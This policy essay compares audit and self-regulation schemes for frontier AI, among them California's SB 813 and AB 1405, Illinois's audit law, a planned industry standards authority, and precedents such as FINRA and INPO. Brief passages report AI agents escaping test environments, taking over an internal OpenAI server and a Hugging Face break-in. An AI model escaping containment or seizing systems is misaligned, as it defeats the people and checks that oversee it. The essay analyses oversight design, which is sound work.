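- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
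- A separate team repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with these re-checks earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they were writing down numbers that would pass. Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in better auditors.

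The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between plants. The heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made the largest cuts. This suggests that truthful reports changed behaviour because an authority could act on them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

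Because Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. AI verification also lacks two things that made the reform easier. Gujarat had a numerical legal limit, and a second team could take readings from the same chimney. An AI auditor who judges whether a company's risk management is adequate gives an opinion, and a second auditor could honestly disagree. Re-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described and reported the scores correctly.

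### Credit ratings before 2008

American credit-rating agencies had the same incentives as auditors under Gujarat's old system. A company that issued bonds chose an agency and paid it for a rating. Financial rules required or encouraged many investors to hold highly rated securities, so issuers needed good ratings to sell their bonds. Hadfield and Clark cite the agencies as a warning and stress that the law shielded them from liability for errors and that no government body formally oversaw their work.

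The results became clear when the housing market collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating during the year. Conflicts of interest explain only part of this, because the agencies also badly misjudged how far house prices could fall nationwide.

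Competition between credit rating agencies seems to have made ratings worse. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This resembles the race among verifiers in the example above, and it happened in a market with only three large sellers.

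In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, much as Duflo and her colleagues had assigned auditors to factories. The final law ordered a study first, and the securities regulator never adopted the system.

### SB 813 as signed

Under California's law, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The state's Government Operations Agency approves the verifiers, which the law calls independent verification organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, but Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027 in an executive order nine days after he signed the law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. No verifier has been approved yet, so the law has had no measurable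 effect on how developers behave.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and metrics they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and are independent of the companies they assess. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, including for misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

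The law is much less definite about what a verifier checks. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. But a verifier can gain approval without performing these audits, and can concentrate on assessing risks by its own methods. The state does not set an outcome for verifiers to achieve, though doing so was the first step in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Each verifier must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on whether its clients' models became safer.

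Companies do not have to hire a verifier to develop or sell AI in California, but those that do gain a small advantage in court. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of this wording is unclear, but courts may treat the audit as a point in the company's favour.

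The bill offered far more when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, because developers could have used a certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. By January 2026 the bill centred on a new state commission on AI standards and safety (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026). A later version also provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the commission and the advanced standard before they passed the law.

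Without the legal defence, an audit is worth much less to a developer. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million. A certificate that defeated every such claim would be worth its expected loss of $10 million. An audit that only cut the chance of losing by a tenth, to 1.8%, would be worth $1 million. A stronger reward would bring verifiers more clients, but it would also make every developer look for the easiest certificate, and injured people would bear the losses from a verifier's mistake. The legislature's choice is defensible, though it leaves a careless developer with almost no reason to take part.

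### A register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a wider group. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out covered audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The executive order also moves the register's opening forward to 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

Auditors must not assess their own work, such as a control system they designed for the client. They also must not take on a client if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count. They cannot assign anyone who held a relevant senior role at the client during the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access. Licensed accountants can meet several of these requirements by following their profession's standards.

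An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, where pay is high, could therefore give it a favourable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate such reports, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of an auditor's work. The client receives the audit report but does not have to publish it, so outsiders will seldom have enough information to complain.

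### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by making audits compulsory, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

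The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework and met the law's other transparency duties. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

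The audit gives outsiders some reason to believe a developer's claims about itself. It would also catch a company that promised a test and skipped it. But, as with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could find full compliance with weak rules that the developer wrote. The state may not see everything either, because a developer protecting trade secrets or security can redact even the copy that officials request.

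The rule on fees leaves the most important conflict of interest in place, because auditors still gain from being rehired. Suppose an annual audit costs 1 and a satisfied developer would keep the same auditor for five years. A lenient auditor expects to earn 5, while a strict one may earn only 1 before losing the client, even though neither fee formally depends on the result. The audit provisions do not require developers to change auditors after a few years, and unlike in California's scheme, the state does not approve auditors in advance.

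The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Accounts of the bill describe a scheme closer to Hadfield and Clark's than either state law is. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, an under secretary would license verifiers under conflict-of-interest rules, developers above certain thresholds would have an outside audit every year, and Congress's audit office would monitor whether there were enough verifiers. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification and was behind SB 813, says the bill would hold both developers and verifiers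 to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk".

Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft by the same sponsors would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse with the outgoing Congress unless it passes first. If Congress passed a law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois could let developers comply with its own act by meeting the federal requirements.

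### The state laws against the Gujarat reform

| | Gujarat's reformed system | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Who chooses the checker? | A random draw | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | No | No, for approved verifiers | No |
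| Does anybody repeat a sample of the work? | Yes, a fifth of the readings | No | No such duty in the audit provisions |
| Who receives the findings? | The regulator | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions |

California matches Gujarat on one of these six points, its rule on fees. Illinois matches it on mandatory checks and fees, and comes close on access to the findings. Neither state changed who chooses and pays the checker, the arrangement that most resembles that of the credit rating agencies before 2008.

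A state could adopt the Gujarat design without much extra money. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee, pay auditors from the fund and assign them by lottery from an approved list. Developers would object to an outsider seeing their most valuable secrets, and conflicts of interest would rule out some auditors. With only a few companies and a few qualified auditors, a lottery might have only one eligible auditor to draw from. Under a simpler rule, the state would choose the auditor, replace it every three years and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The auditor would then have little to gain from pleasing the developer.

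### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the California laws object mainly to companies checking themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that the state cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework". The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, according to Citizen Portal. The comparison also weakens the case for the laws as they stand, because publicly traded companies must publish their audited accounts.

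The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because nobody had agreed objective standards for judging AI auditors. It warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. This is the strongest criticism of the law, which requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, and few exist for frontier risks. Registered auditors file descriptions of their own procedures, but registration is little evidence that those procedures work. The agency may choose better criteria for the verifiers it approves under SB 813, which requires it to consult AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

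Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The laws require the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept equivalent audits, which should limit duplication. Companies that operate across the country would still prefer one federal scheme, and Representative Scott Peters supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

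When it supported both California laws, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Supporting the laws committed it to little, since neither requires it to hire a verifier. Anthropic has backed outside checks most clearly in its own promises, including one in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Clark's part in the original proposal also shows that some people who would be customers of private regulators are interested in the idea.

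Large developers have commercial reasons to support verification, since they can afford audits more easily than small rivals and a certificate may reassure business customers. Those motives are not a reason to reject verification, but they make the developers' views on the remaining design questions worth watching. The expert group that Newsom's order convened had until 16 November to recommend whether verifiers should work on site at frontier companies and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. A developer that supported those steps, along with a state-appointed auditor, would be accepting checks by an auditor it could not choose or dismiss.

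## The plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Under the California and Illinois laws, each developer deals with its own auditor. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Developers would instead all answer to the same organisation, so none could gain by finding a more lenient checker than its rivals had. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning one for frontier AI in 2026, but in early December it was still only a plan.

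### How the government dropped out

Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind co-founder then running Google's AI work, published the original proposal on 14 July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body, funded by developers, that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which polices them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

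The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a plan in which a developer would submit its model to the self-regulatory body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, review would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, so a careless developer could no longer avoid the tests by opting out. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and computing power.

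Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it lacked support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, connects the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

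Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises its three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators permanent access to verify their safety measures, frontier companies would coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

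The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI had to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in after it happened. An evaluator with permanent access inside the company might have questioned the decision in June to let a hacking test continue after an alarm. But a company that invites an evaluator in can also end the arrangement, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed instead that competing companies test one another's models before release. They have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults in a rival's model. But they would also learn how capable each other's unreleased models were, which can make a race riskier. An independent evaluator could keep that information confidential.

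### What the authority would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

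李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The third could be the most useful. Much of the trouble with the White House pledges of 2023 came from their vagueness, and if the companies agreed on what each promise meant, outsiders could recognise a breach. Such an agreement could also do harm if the companies settled on the weakest interpretation.

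The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. Nobody had settled how the authority and the center would divide the work.

Membership was also open. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, though these developers could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. The three organisers would therefore have a lot of influence over which of their competitors had to be assessed.

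The group discussed people from both political parties for chief executive, chair and similar posts. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The organisers had not yet approached some of these people. Respected leaders would make the authority more credible, but they could do little if its rules gave them no power over members. Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The companies have not published a budget either. Without government funding, the money would presumably come from the members.

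The available evidence does not show that the authority is operating. OpenAI described work in progress, The Information reported a target date, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December. On 4 December all three attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for a different set of voluntary principles, which King Charles had sponsored. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, backed those principles and plans to spend more time on policy.

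### The Forum and the White House accord

The Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group, already does some of what the proposed body would do. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It funds safety research and publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It does not grade or punish its members.

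The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned authority |
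|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that choose to join | Six signatories | Not settled |
| What is required | Cooperation on research and shared information | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Common rules for tests, incident reports and audits |
| Who checks | Nobody | An auditor that each company picks, and its own board | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority itself |
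| What a breach costs | No published penalty | Reputation | Not set out |
| What has changed | Shared guidance and an information-sharing agreement | Dates for the first steps | Nothing yet |

The accord has the wider membership because it includes Meta and xAI, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two signatories could both comply even if their auditors checked completely different things.

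CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. But the companies will choose auditors before any authority exists to accredit them, and an authority that the same companies fund may find it awkward to reject an auditor they already employ.

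李 quotes a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new body. The Forum's record partly supports that doubt. It had already brought together the three companies that now plan the authority, and according to Fladgate, all three confirmed in 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments. The authority would be an improvement only if it could penalise members that broke the rules.

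### How much a club can punish its members

A company can resign from a voluntary body, so it will never pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. In the two-developer example, caution became the better choice once the average fine exceeded 1. Suppose membership of the authority is worth 1.5 to a developer, because some customers prefer members, and the authority detects half of all breaches. The largest possible average fine per breach is then 0.75, which is too small to make caution the better choice. If membership were worth 3, the maximum would be 1.5, which is enough.

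A weak authority could still help developers that already prefer to be careful when their rivals are, because even a small fine means they need to trust one another less. But if a developer would gain a lot by going fast while its rivals are careful, the authority has to make membership valuable or make leaving impossible. Older industries have tried both approaches, although one industry used neither.

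### FINRA

An American brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. A firm that FINRA expels loses its business, so paying even a very large fine is usually better than leaving. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them, and suspends or bars individual brokers. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

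Congress took decades to require US brokers to join a self-regulatory body. It let brokers' associations register with the SEC in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor was founded the following year. Firms could stay outside and deal with the SEC directly until 1983, when Congress required them to join. Hassabis's proposal also moves from voluntary to compulsory, but an AI body would need to make that change much faster.

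FINRA's powers have not eliminated misconduct, but its public disciplinary records let researchers study how common it is. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used those records and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of them found another in the industry within a year. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades, and neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. It is hard to tell how much worse the industry would have been without FINRA, since no comparable group of brokers works outside it.

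A 2024 court case shows why the missing public regulator matters. A federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought the Constitution was likely to forbid a private body from deciding alone who may do business. If Congress gave an AI authority the power to keep models off the American market, the same reasoning would apply, so the authority would need a government agency above it. Without a law granting that power, the authority could not keep a model off the market.

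Supervision does not settle who controls the body's decisions. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but a proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members' interests can drift towards the industry's over time. The proposal would separate three jobs. Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean would be funded without money from AI companies, developers would fund shared testing tools, and evaluation would be structurally separate from both. This split looks practical because writing definitions costs far less than the computing power needed for large tests. It would also be a stronger protection against industry influence than a well-known chair.

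### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, a year after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association, adopted it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first they judged their own progress. No outside verification was required, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

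Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than other firms, and some of the results suggest that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that it is difficult to regulate an industry from within without explicit sanctions.

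The finding held up when Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used matched comparisons over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They found that plants of participating firms had toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than similar plants of non-participating firms.

But the same two researchers found in another study that participation cut accidents at plants by more than half. Both results make sense if a company bears more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. A fire destroys its own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have reason to follow good advice on preventing fires. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, and advice alone does not change that. If so, a voluntary AI authority could do well on problems that hurt developers themselves, such as stolen model weights or agents that ignore customers' instructions, but it would do less about a model that helps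 a stranger build a weapon.

After years of criticism, the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which brought the programme closer to ISO 14001.

### The nuclear industry's INPO

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO.

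INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches the operators at work for a week or more and looks for weaknesses beyond breaches of the law. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The rating stays confidential, but the heads of all the utilities learn how each plant did at a closed annual meeting, where a chief executive with a bad plant has to face the people whose business that plant endangers. The utilities' mutual insurer requires membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

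Secrecy helps managers and employees speak frankly, because a weakness they admit to a visiting engineer cannot appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy also leaves the public unable to judge INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the NRC. For several years INPO criticised how Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, but the company's managers did not correct the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that its senior management was at fault, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988. The plant stayed shut until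 1989.

Peer pressure had failed for years while the company could ignore it with few consequences. After the shutdown, the same criticism helped remove the people in charge. INPO still did something the NRC could not easily have done itself, because a regulator that demands a change of chief executive invites a legal fight. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the industry knowing that a government regulator stands behind it.

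In 1980 American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. That share rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Reliability is only an indirect measure of safety, but a plant that seldom has to stop suddenly is usually well run.

INPO was not the only reason performance improved. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning, so its inspectors and INPO's teams were working toward the same goals. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), also linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to the sale of plants to independent companies and the concentration of ownership. No American nuclear utility stayed outside INPO, so researchers have no comparison group for measuring its effect.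 INPO and the NRC together still missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

The sale of plants also tests whether competition erodes safety, because it moved them from regulated prices to electricity markets, where an hour of lost output costs the owner more. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate at the plants that were sold, and improved on some measures. With both INPO and the NRC overseeing the plants, stronger competition did not lead to a race to the bottom.

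INPO would be harder to copy in frontier AI because developers compete for the same customers. In INPO's first two decades, most utilities were regional monopolies and lost nothing by teaching each other. An engineer on loan from a rival AI developer would see what the host company most wants to hide. AI developers have some sense of shared fate, since the Hugging Face break-in brought demands for regulation of the whole industry, but it is weaker than it was among nuclear utilities, and no insurer plays a similar part. Large customers or cloud providers could fill some of that gap by insisting on good ratings.

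### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November Cohere signed the Paris declaration on AI safety alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as simple resistance to rules.

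American antitrust law addresses both halves of the complaint. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, which is close to the argument about a race to the bottom. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Ten years later it held that makers of steel electrical conduit could be liable for packing a standards association's meeting to keep a rival's plastic product out of the association's code.

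Members would run little antitrust risk by agreeing on a common testing method, a common form for incident reports and a list of qualified auditors, provided outsiders can comment and appeal. Agreeing to delay new models would carry a large risk, because customers would wait longer and the companies would spend less on competing. Outsiders may struggle to tell a safety pause from a cartel, but they could check whether the delay ends when a model passes published tests and whether members keep competing on price.

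Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging", Fladgate reports. His suspicion is reasonable, but there is a precedent for a narrow waiver. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes.

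Removing government oversight from the plan made the antitrust problem worse. Courts have sometimes held that antitrust law does not reach conduct the SEC supervises, since an agency has already weighed its effect on competition. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, so its members would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law or on a waiver that the antitrust agencies do not seem eager to support.

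### Small, open and foreign developers

Testing costs burden small companies more than large ones. A $2 million assessment would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year and 2% from one that earns $100 million. A 30-day wait would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty. Charging members in proportion to revenue would solve much of this problem. Testing only models above a capability threshold would also help, since most small developers' models would fall below it.

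Exempting companies for other reasons is riskier. Meta is a large company, and a first round that left it out would burden only its three rivals. Open models are also the hardest to correct after release, because the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies. A review before release therefore matters more for a powerful open model than for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. The body should probably answer the complaint about exclusion by giving open-model developers votes on the standards and then applying the standards to them.

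Under Hassabis's proposal, a Chinese or French company would eventually have had to pass the tests to deploy a model in the United States, but a purely private authority cannot require that. Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of governments on AI regulation.

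Nuclear operators have cooperated across such borders. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which held its founding meeting in Moscow in 1989 and sends peer reviewers to plants in the East and the West. However, Soviet and American operators did not compete for customers, and their governments did not regard well-run power stations as strategic weapons.

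Unlike FINRA's inspections, tests of frontier models can also produce information with military value. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. It would have to decide what to share with intelligence agencies, and sharing more with American agencies would make foreign developers trust it less.

### Whether the authority would take the place of law

Critics also fear that legislators will treat an industry body as a reason to do nothing. At a safety event in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. There are grounds for this fear. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but by the end of September the White House was endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White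 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

INPO's accreditation programme once took the place of a federal rule on training nuclear workers. Congress told the NRC in 1983 to set rules or guidance for this training. The NRC relied on INPO's programme instead, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that this did not satisfy the statute. The NRC issued a binding training rule in 1993. INPO's programme continued, but a plant that left it would now still have to comply with the rule.

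One argument for a voluntary body is that it can prepare the way for a law by testing which rules work. The signatories of the White House's four-point AI accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). OpenAI's June statement on shared standards also calls for a durable American framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These statements would mean more if the companies backed a particular bill with a date in it.

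Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, offered a public alternative on 7 October. Under her plan, as reported by the government technology publication MeriTalk, the standards agency NIST would write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of human control and agents that escape from secure tests. Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously. Independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model, and developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need.

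Cantwell's incident rules are broader than California's. Developers would have to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' takeover of an internal server on 5 July, even though nobody had been hurt. She also wants a secure channel with China for serious AI incidents, and protections for workers and children that fall outside the authority's reported remit.

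| Question | Planned authority | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The industry's own body | NIST |
| Can a developer decline? | Apparently, since no law requires it to join | No, if Congress enacts it |
| Do testers have a right of access? | Only if members grant it | Yes |
| How soon could it start? | By early 2027, on the organisers' timetable | Only after Congress passes a law |

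A private authority could develop tests and train auditors while Congress debated, and NIST could later adopt whatever proved sound and make it binding on companies that had not joined. NIST would need many more technical staff to judge the authority's work instead of copying it, and MeriTalk's outline gives no budget. Cantwell's framework is a statement of principles, not yet a law, and senators left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive AI package.
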